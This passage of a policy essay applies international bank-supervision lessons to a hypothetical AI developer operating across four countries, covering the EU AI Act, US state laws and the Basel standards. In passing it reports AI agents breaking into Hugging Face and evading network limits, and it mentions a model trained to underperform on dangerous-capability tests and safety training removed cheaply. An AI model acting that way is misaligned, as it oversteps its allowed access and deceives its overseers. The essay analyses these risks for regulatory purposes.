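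The developer's parts depend on one another, as BCCI's did. An agent in country D can only be as reliable as the model in C. That model depends on the training in B and on the directors in A, who decide when it is ready for release. The authority in D can watch what an agent does in a hospital, much as a host authority could read a branch's ledgers, but it can't learn from this how the model behaved in tests.

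This division would matter a great deal if states agreed to limit what people may hand over to AI. Suppose all four countries adopt a rule that an AI system may not both build its own successor and judge whether that successor is safe. In B, Brindle's current model writes most of the code that trains the next one. In C, it runs the safety tests and grades the results. In A, the directors approve the release after reading a summary that the model wrote. The group has broken the rule, but no authority sees a breach, because the one in B sees only a company using AI to write code, the one in C sees only automated testing, and the one in A sees only a board making a decision.

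*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process within organisations, in which people give control away "one delegation at a time". If this is right, a limit has to apply to all the delegations taken together, just as a limit on a bank's lending to one borrower applies to the total of its loans to that borrower.

### What the laws in force would show each authority

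To apply real laws, suppose A is the United States, D is a member state of the European Union, and B and C have no AI safety laws of their own. Brindle's parent is in California, and Brindle has customers in New York and Illinois.

The EU's AI Act has the longest reach, covering any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union. The provider is the company that offers the model under its own name. If that is Brindle Cloud, the Act covers the model even though none of the training took place in Europe. A provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the model's documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. Brindle Agents could take this role, although its staff would know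 about the training only from the documents.

The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the provider to withdraw it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

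These powers go further than those the Bank of England had as host to BCCI, because the AI Office can examine Brindle's central product as well as its European business. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that, days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. Iceland's FME had a few more staff than that and could not keep up with three banks.

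The AI Office shares the supervision of systems built for particular tasks, such as Brindle's agents, with national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as an agent that decides who gets a loan, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". So for now, European law gives the authority in D less say over the agents working in D's hospitals than it gives the AI Office over the model behind them.

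Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice give the AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of approving it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). The paper also says that foreign companies must comply with the whole code to enter the EU market, but this can't be right, because the code is voluntary. Brindle could refuse to sign and show another way that it obeys the Act.

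In the United States, Brindle would deal with state governments. The dates for California and New York below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | What brings a company under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documents, testing, incident reports | Putting a model on the EU market |
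| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Stricter rules for sensitive uses | The use of a particular system |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | The group's revenue and the computation behind one model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Being a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million |
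| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Being a large frontier developer |

California counts revenue across the group. Its strictest duties apply to a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year "together with its affiliates". If Brindle's companies earned $50 million in A, nothing in B, $250 million in C and $250 million in D, none would exceed the threshold alone, but the group's $550 million would.

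The other threshold is more than 10^26 operations to train a single model. Suppose Brindle used 8 × 10^25 in B and 4 × 10^25 in C, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. California's law counts later training by "the developer", but it mentions affiliates only in the revenue test. Brindle's lawyers could argue that Brindle Cloud is a different developer and that its share doesn't count. A court might well reject this, but California officials would first have to find out about the work in C.

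California would also receive summaries of the risks from Brindle's own use of its most advanced models, but it could not send inspectors to B or C to verify the summaries. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, the successor to the banking supervisor that turned BCCI away in 1976, to oversee developers. The department has no more power abroad than California does.

The least visible part of the group is its internal work. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that tools a developer builds only for its own use remain largely outside formal regulation, although developers often use their most capable models internally first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU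 learned of it from a company's blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, and even with them it would depend on a developer to report what happened in a test abroad.

### How the group could avoid scrutiny

A company can also obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a company might avoid the Act altogether, claim an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties, and a group like Brindle could try all three.

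To escape the Act, Brindle could put a person between the model and Europe. The model in C would assess a loan application, and a clerk in B would read the assessment and send a decision to the bank in D. Brindle could then argue that Europe had received a human decision and no AI output. The drafters foresaw some of this, and the Act's preamble covers output "intended to be used in the Union". The arrangement would also undermine an agreement to keep people in charge of such decisions. If the clerk handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice even without such pressure.

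The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Brindle Training could describe its work that way, although Brindle Cloud later used data and models from that work in its products. The transfer would be harder to trace because the two companies are in different countries.

Whether a model is classed as a systemic risk depends heavily on the computation used to train it, which a developer can rearrange. Brindle could train a very large model in B, keep it for internal use, and use it to train a smaller model with fewer than 10^25 operations. Customers in D would get the smaller model, which might perform nearly as well. Brindle could also spread training over so many sites that nobody could easily add up the total, or train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

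Finally, the companies could shift responsibility. Brindle Cloud could define the model's intended uses narrowly, so that a customer who used it for something else took on the provider's duties. Brindle Agents could adapt the model with written instructions instead of further training, and argue that it had not changed the model enough to become a provider. The duties might then fall on whoever knew least about how the model worked.

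These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act, and no court had interpreted it when they wrote. They cite compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some systems, which is little for a company with $550 million in revenue. A large developer seems more likely to avoid the Act to escape delay or unwelcome questions. The remedies Yew and colleagues propose include clearer rules on human go-betweens, independent risk assessments and a standard way to count computation across sites. All would help the AI Office, but it would still lack a reliable view of what happened in B.

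### The four Basel standards applied to Brindle

The Basel standards of 1992 were designed for a bank whose operations no single country's supervisor could see in full. With little change, they can serve as duties for Brindle and its supervisors.

| Basel standard | Equivalent for Brindle |
|---|---|
| A capable home authority supervises the whole group | The authority in A receives records from all four companies, checks them on site, and can forbid company structures or contracts that block its view |
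| Home and host authorities both consent to a new office | Brindle needs approval from A and from the host before it opens a large training site, stores model weights in another country or starts selling agents there |
| The home authority can gather information abroad | Inspectors from A, or an agreed auditor, can read training records in B, records of access to the weights in C and agents' activity logs in D |
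| A host may restrict or refuse the group | If A cannot do its part, D may keep Brindle out, or limit what its agents may do and supervise them itself |

No authority meets the first standard today. California receives reports from the parent but cannot verify them abroad. The AI Office has the strongest powers over the model, but it is a host authority. It may also be unclear which country is home. If the directors met in A twice a year and everyone who ran the group worked in C, the authority in C would be better placed to lead. Europe's head-office rule of 1995 dealt with that problem for banks, and a similar rule could require an AI developer to put its parent company where its managers work.

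Joint consent would have to come much faster than it did for banks. The Federal Reserve's reviews of foreign banks took most of a year even after it sped them up, and a developer may replace its model in less time. Authorities could approve a country and a set of security conditions in advance. Brindle would then need a new decision only when it entered another country or gave its agents substantially wider powers.

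Hospitals and banks in D would object to foreign inspectors reading their agents' logs. The authority in A needs to know what permissions the agents had, what they did and how they failed. It could do without patients' records, just as a bank's home authority seldom needs depositors' names. Brindle could remove names from the logs, and if an investigation required them, the host could attach conditions to their release.

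If the authority in A could not do the job, D would have to protect itself. It could require Brindle Agents to keep its own logs and be able to shut down every local agent without help from C. This would limit the damage in D, but the company would still depend on a model it had not trained and could not repair, much as Kaupthing's British subsidiary depended on cash from its parent.

### Group-wide records in place of accounts

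A bank's home authority starts from consolidated accounts. The nearest equivalent for Brindle would be a set of records covering every company under the same control:

- Computing: each large training run, with its sites, chips and total number of operations.
- Models: each version, the earlier model it came from, and the location of every copy of its weights.
- Deployments: internal uses as well as sales. For agents, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register giving each one a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.
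- Tests and incidents: who tested which version and with what access, and what went wrong, including near misses.

Adding up the companies' reports would not be enough. Suppose an outside firm spends 1,000 hours testing the model in B, and the companies in C and D cite the same tests to their own authorities. Suppose also that agents get around limits on their network access once in B, twice in C and three times in D.

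| | B | C | D | Added up | Group record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Hours of outside testing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Times agents evaded network limits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6, all from one fault |

The testing hours count three times, just as capital can count twice in a banking group. The incidents, however, are divided among the authorities, so each sees only a few local mishaps, while the group's full record points to a fault in the model.

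The records would also have to include companies that Brindle's owners controlled outside the official group. If the founders had a private research company that trained models on Brindle's data, leaving it out would repeat the auditors' mistake with ICIC.

Financial accounts have a built-in check, because one company's loan is another's debt. Mehta points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent for an auditor to test. But outsiders hold matching records for some of the entries. Chip makers know what they sold, power companies know how much electricity a data centre used, and customers have their own logs of what agents did. A false training record in B would have to agree with the electricity bill. No outside record would show whether the 1,000 hours of testing were done well.

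### Proposals that borrow from bank supervision

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, suggested in January 2024 that governments could draw on financial regulators' experience of working together (Prakash, 2024, *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). He said AI's problems were impossible to solve without an international agreement, but did not describe what the agreement should contain.

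Supervision could start with existing authorities. Regulators of finance, competition, data protection and telecommunications would first pool their knowledge of AI within each country, and the national groups would then cooperate across borders. In June 2023 Britain's group, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, launched an international network and hosted counterparts from Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. This approach needs no treaty, and it would help regulators who can't match the salaries AI companies pay. But for Brindle it would produce something like BCCI's college, which would still have no leader even though its members would be better informed.

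Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from questions to orders, and can ultimately stop the bank from acting. They want a team with those three features in every leading AI company, funded from a common pool. The team could halt a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

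The proposal would begin with voluntary publication of who holds which powers, then move to contracts and finally to laws. New York's banks took a similar path in the nineteenth century, when their clearing house examined members and expelled those that failed, long before much of this work came under federal law. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea, but the criticism of evaluators without powers is sound, since Price Waterhouse had access to BCCI's books for years and could not make anyone act.

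The plan is weakest for a group like Brindle. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing a stop could "move the work to a jurisdiction the contract does not reach". If a team in country A halted a training run, Brindle might restart it in country B. The contract would at least have to bind the parent and every company it controls. Even then, a court in country B might not enforce it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think durable supervision will need legislation.

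Mehta borrows from Basel III, the capital and liquidity rules that the Basel Committee wrote after the 2008 crisis. In place of capital requirements, Mehta proposes safety requirements that rise with three measures. The first multiplies the computation used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model can act and one for how widely people use it. Suppose Brindle's model scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.4 for worldwide use, with use in D contributing 0.1 of that 0.4. The group's figure is 1.2 × 10^26 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2.4 × 10^25. An authority in D that counted only local use would get 6 × 10^24, a quarter of the true figure.

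The second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Mehta's provisional weights are 1 for testers who can examine a model's inner workings and 0.2 for those who can only use it as customers do. If Brindle's outside testers were fully independent but had only customer access, their 1,000 hours would count as 200, compared with the 3,000 that the three companies reported. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A worrying result on any of the three measures would lead to more testing, independent audits, tighter isolation or a slower release.

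Each country would have a coordinator to collect reports, such as the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute. Mehta suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security to receive reports in the United States. Coordinators would use the same reporting format and recognise one another's work. This is the only one of the proposals that provides for coordination between countries, but Mehta designed it to detect dangers building up across many companies. If B's and C's coordinators each had half of Brindle's records, the scheme would not specify which of them had to combine them. Mutual recognition could make matters worse if each accepted the other's partial report as complete. Applying the 1992 standards would fill that gap by giving each developer a designated home authority.

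### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Authorities can freeze a bank's assets where they are held, but a model can be in several places at once. If Brindle's weights fill one terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them to another country in about 13 minutes. Seizing the servers in C would not stop anyone who held another copy. Ring-fencing therefore works for agents, chips and customers' data, but not for the model itself. A home authority would have to control access to the weights before they were copied abroad, since it could do little afterwards.

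One advantage of copying for supervisors is that, if every country uses the same model, an authority with full access to one copy can learn about all of them. The Bank of England, by contrast, could not judge BCCI's Cayman loans by examining its London branches. An authority that tested one copy would need to confirm that Brindle was serving the same version, which it could do by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

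Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download the weights and run or modify them. Brindle's records would end on the day it published a model. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. People can run compressed versions of some of them on ordinary computers that no cloud company monitors. Researchers cited by Gomes removed a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Their method also worked on a closed model that customers could retrain through its developer's service, so keeping the weights private would not be a complete defence.

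Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives would push users towards less visible models and hurt poorer countries that cannot train their own. Gomes proposes building safeguards into chips instead, backed by an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips already in use lack these safeguards, so this could not soon replace the supervision of developers. An authority could still require developers to get its approval before publishing the weights of a very capable model, because until then there is a company to supervise.

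Rivalry between governments may be the most serious obstacle. The Basel Committee's members competed over banking, but they all wanted to avoid another failure like Herstatt's. AI also has military uses, and a government may regard its leading developer as a national asset. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes governments dropping safety rules for fear that a rival will pull ahead. It argues that such leads are too short to be worth the risk, since the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. That argument may persuade a government to regulate its own companies, but not necessarily to open their data centres to foreign supervisors.

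Even a friendly home authority may protect its own company, as Iceland's FME did with Landsbanki. Mehta adds that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or force them to cooperate with its intelligence services. Strict limits on what the records contain and who may use them would reduce that danger. Rivals can sometimes accept inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a model. If A and B were rivals, D would probably have to fall back on the fourth standard and restrict the group or keep it out.

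There is also no agreed measure of risk that could serve the role capital does in banking. Mehta accepts that the three proposed measures are estimates, that companies would try to manipulate them, and that they could give false assurance. Banks manipulated their own risk estimates too, and the Basel Committee responded by requiring that their figures not fall below 72.5 per cent of what its standard method produces. Mehta suggests that developers should likewise publish both their own figure and a standard one. But even a perfect measure would not absorb losses, which is capital's most useful property. More testing makes a failure less likely but provides no money to cover the damage if one occurs, and central bank lending cannot undo that damage.

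This objection weakens proposals based on Basel III more than it weakens consolidated supervision, because the 1992 standards contained no ratio. They required someone to have reliable information about the whole group and the power to act on it, and BCCI's supervisors had neither. An authority can discover that the model in C tested its own successor without putting a number on Brindle's risk.

Speed is a problem for both. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, even though they worked inside one company and had full access. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long independent testers took to check it. If Brindle built a model in three months and checking it took five, the authority in A would still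 be studying the old model when its successor was ready. The authority would need the power to delay the successor's release, since a faster exchange of reports between countries would not close the gap.

### What would make a developer accept supervision

Without a treaty, a country's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to the country's market. A country where Brindle sells its services can set conditions on those sales, as the Federal Reserve did for foreign banks after 1991. Yew and colleagues expect developers to look for loopholes in the AI Act because they don't want to give up revenue from the EU. A small country has less leverage, since Brindle might leave, and a country of any size has none over a developer that sells no services there.

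Brindle also needs chips, electricity and buildings, and few countries can offer them on the necessary scale. Only 39 countries host the large public cloud companies' data centres, and only 30 of those countries offer AI chips, according to research cited by Gomes. The United States had roughly three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters in 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. A developer of very large models therefore can't hide in a small offshore centre as easily as BCCI did. The United States has already used its control of chips to restrict Chinese developers, and it could use the same control to require safety records from data centres. But this concentration gives the most power to two rival states, and smuggling limits even their power. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

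Evidence from one company and from other industries suggests, but does not prove, that large developers will put up with a good deal of regulation to keep European customers. Developers often warn that strict rules will drive them away, and OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming Act. OpenAI stayed, and in 2026 it was among more than 180 organisations that signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, 高 reports. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

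This evidence concerns companies leaving a market altogether. Brindle could more easily keep selling in D while moving its training from one lenient country to another. The authority in D can respond only by setting conditions for access that cover the whole group. It could refuse to let Brindle's agents work in D's banks and hospitals unless the parent supplied verified records from B and C and promised to report any move. BCCI's host authorities could have set the same kind of condition before they let the bank in.
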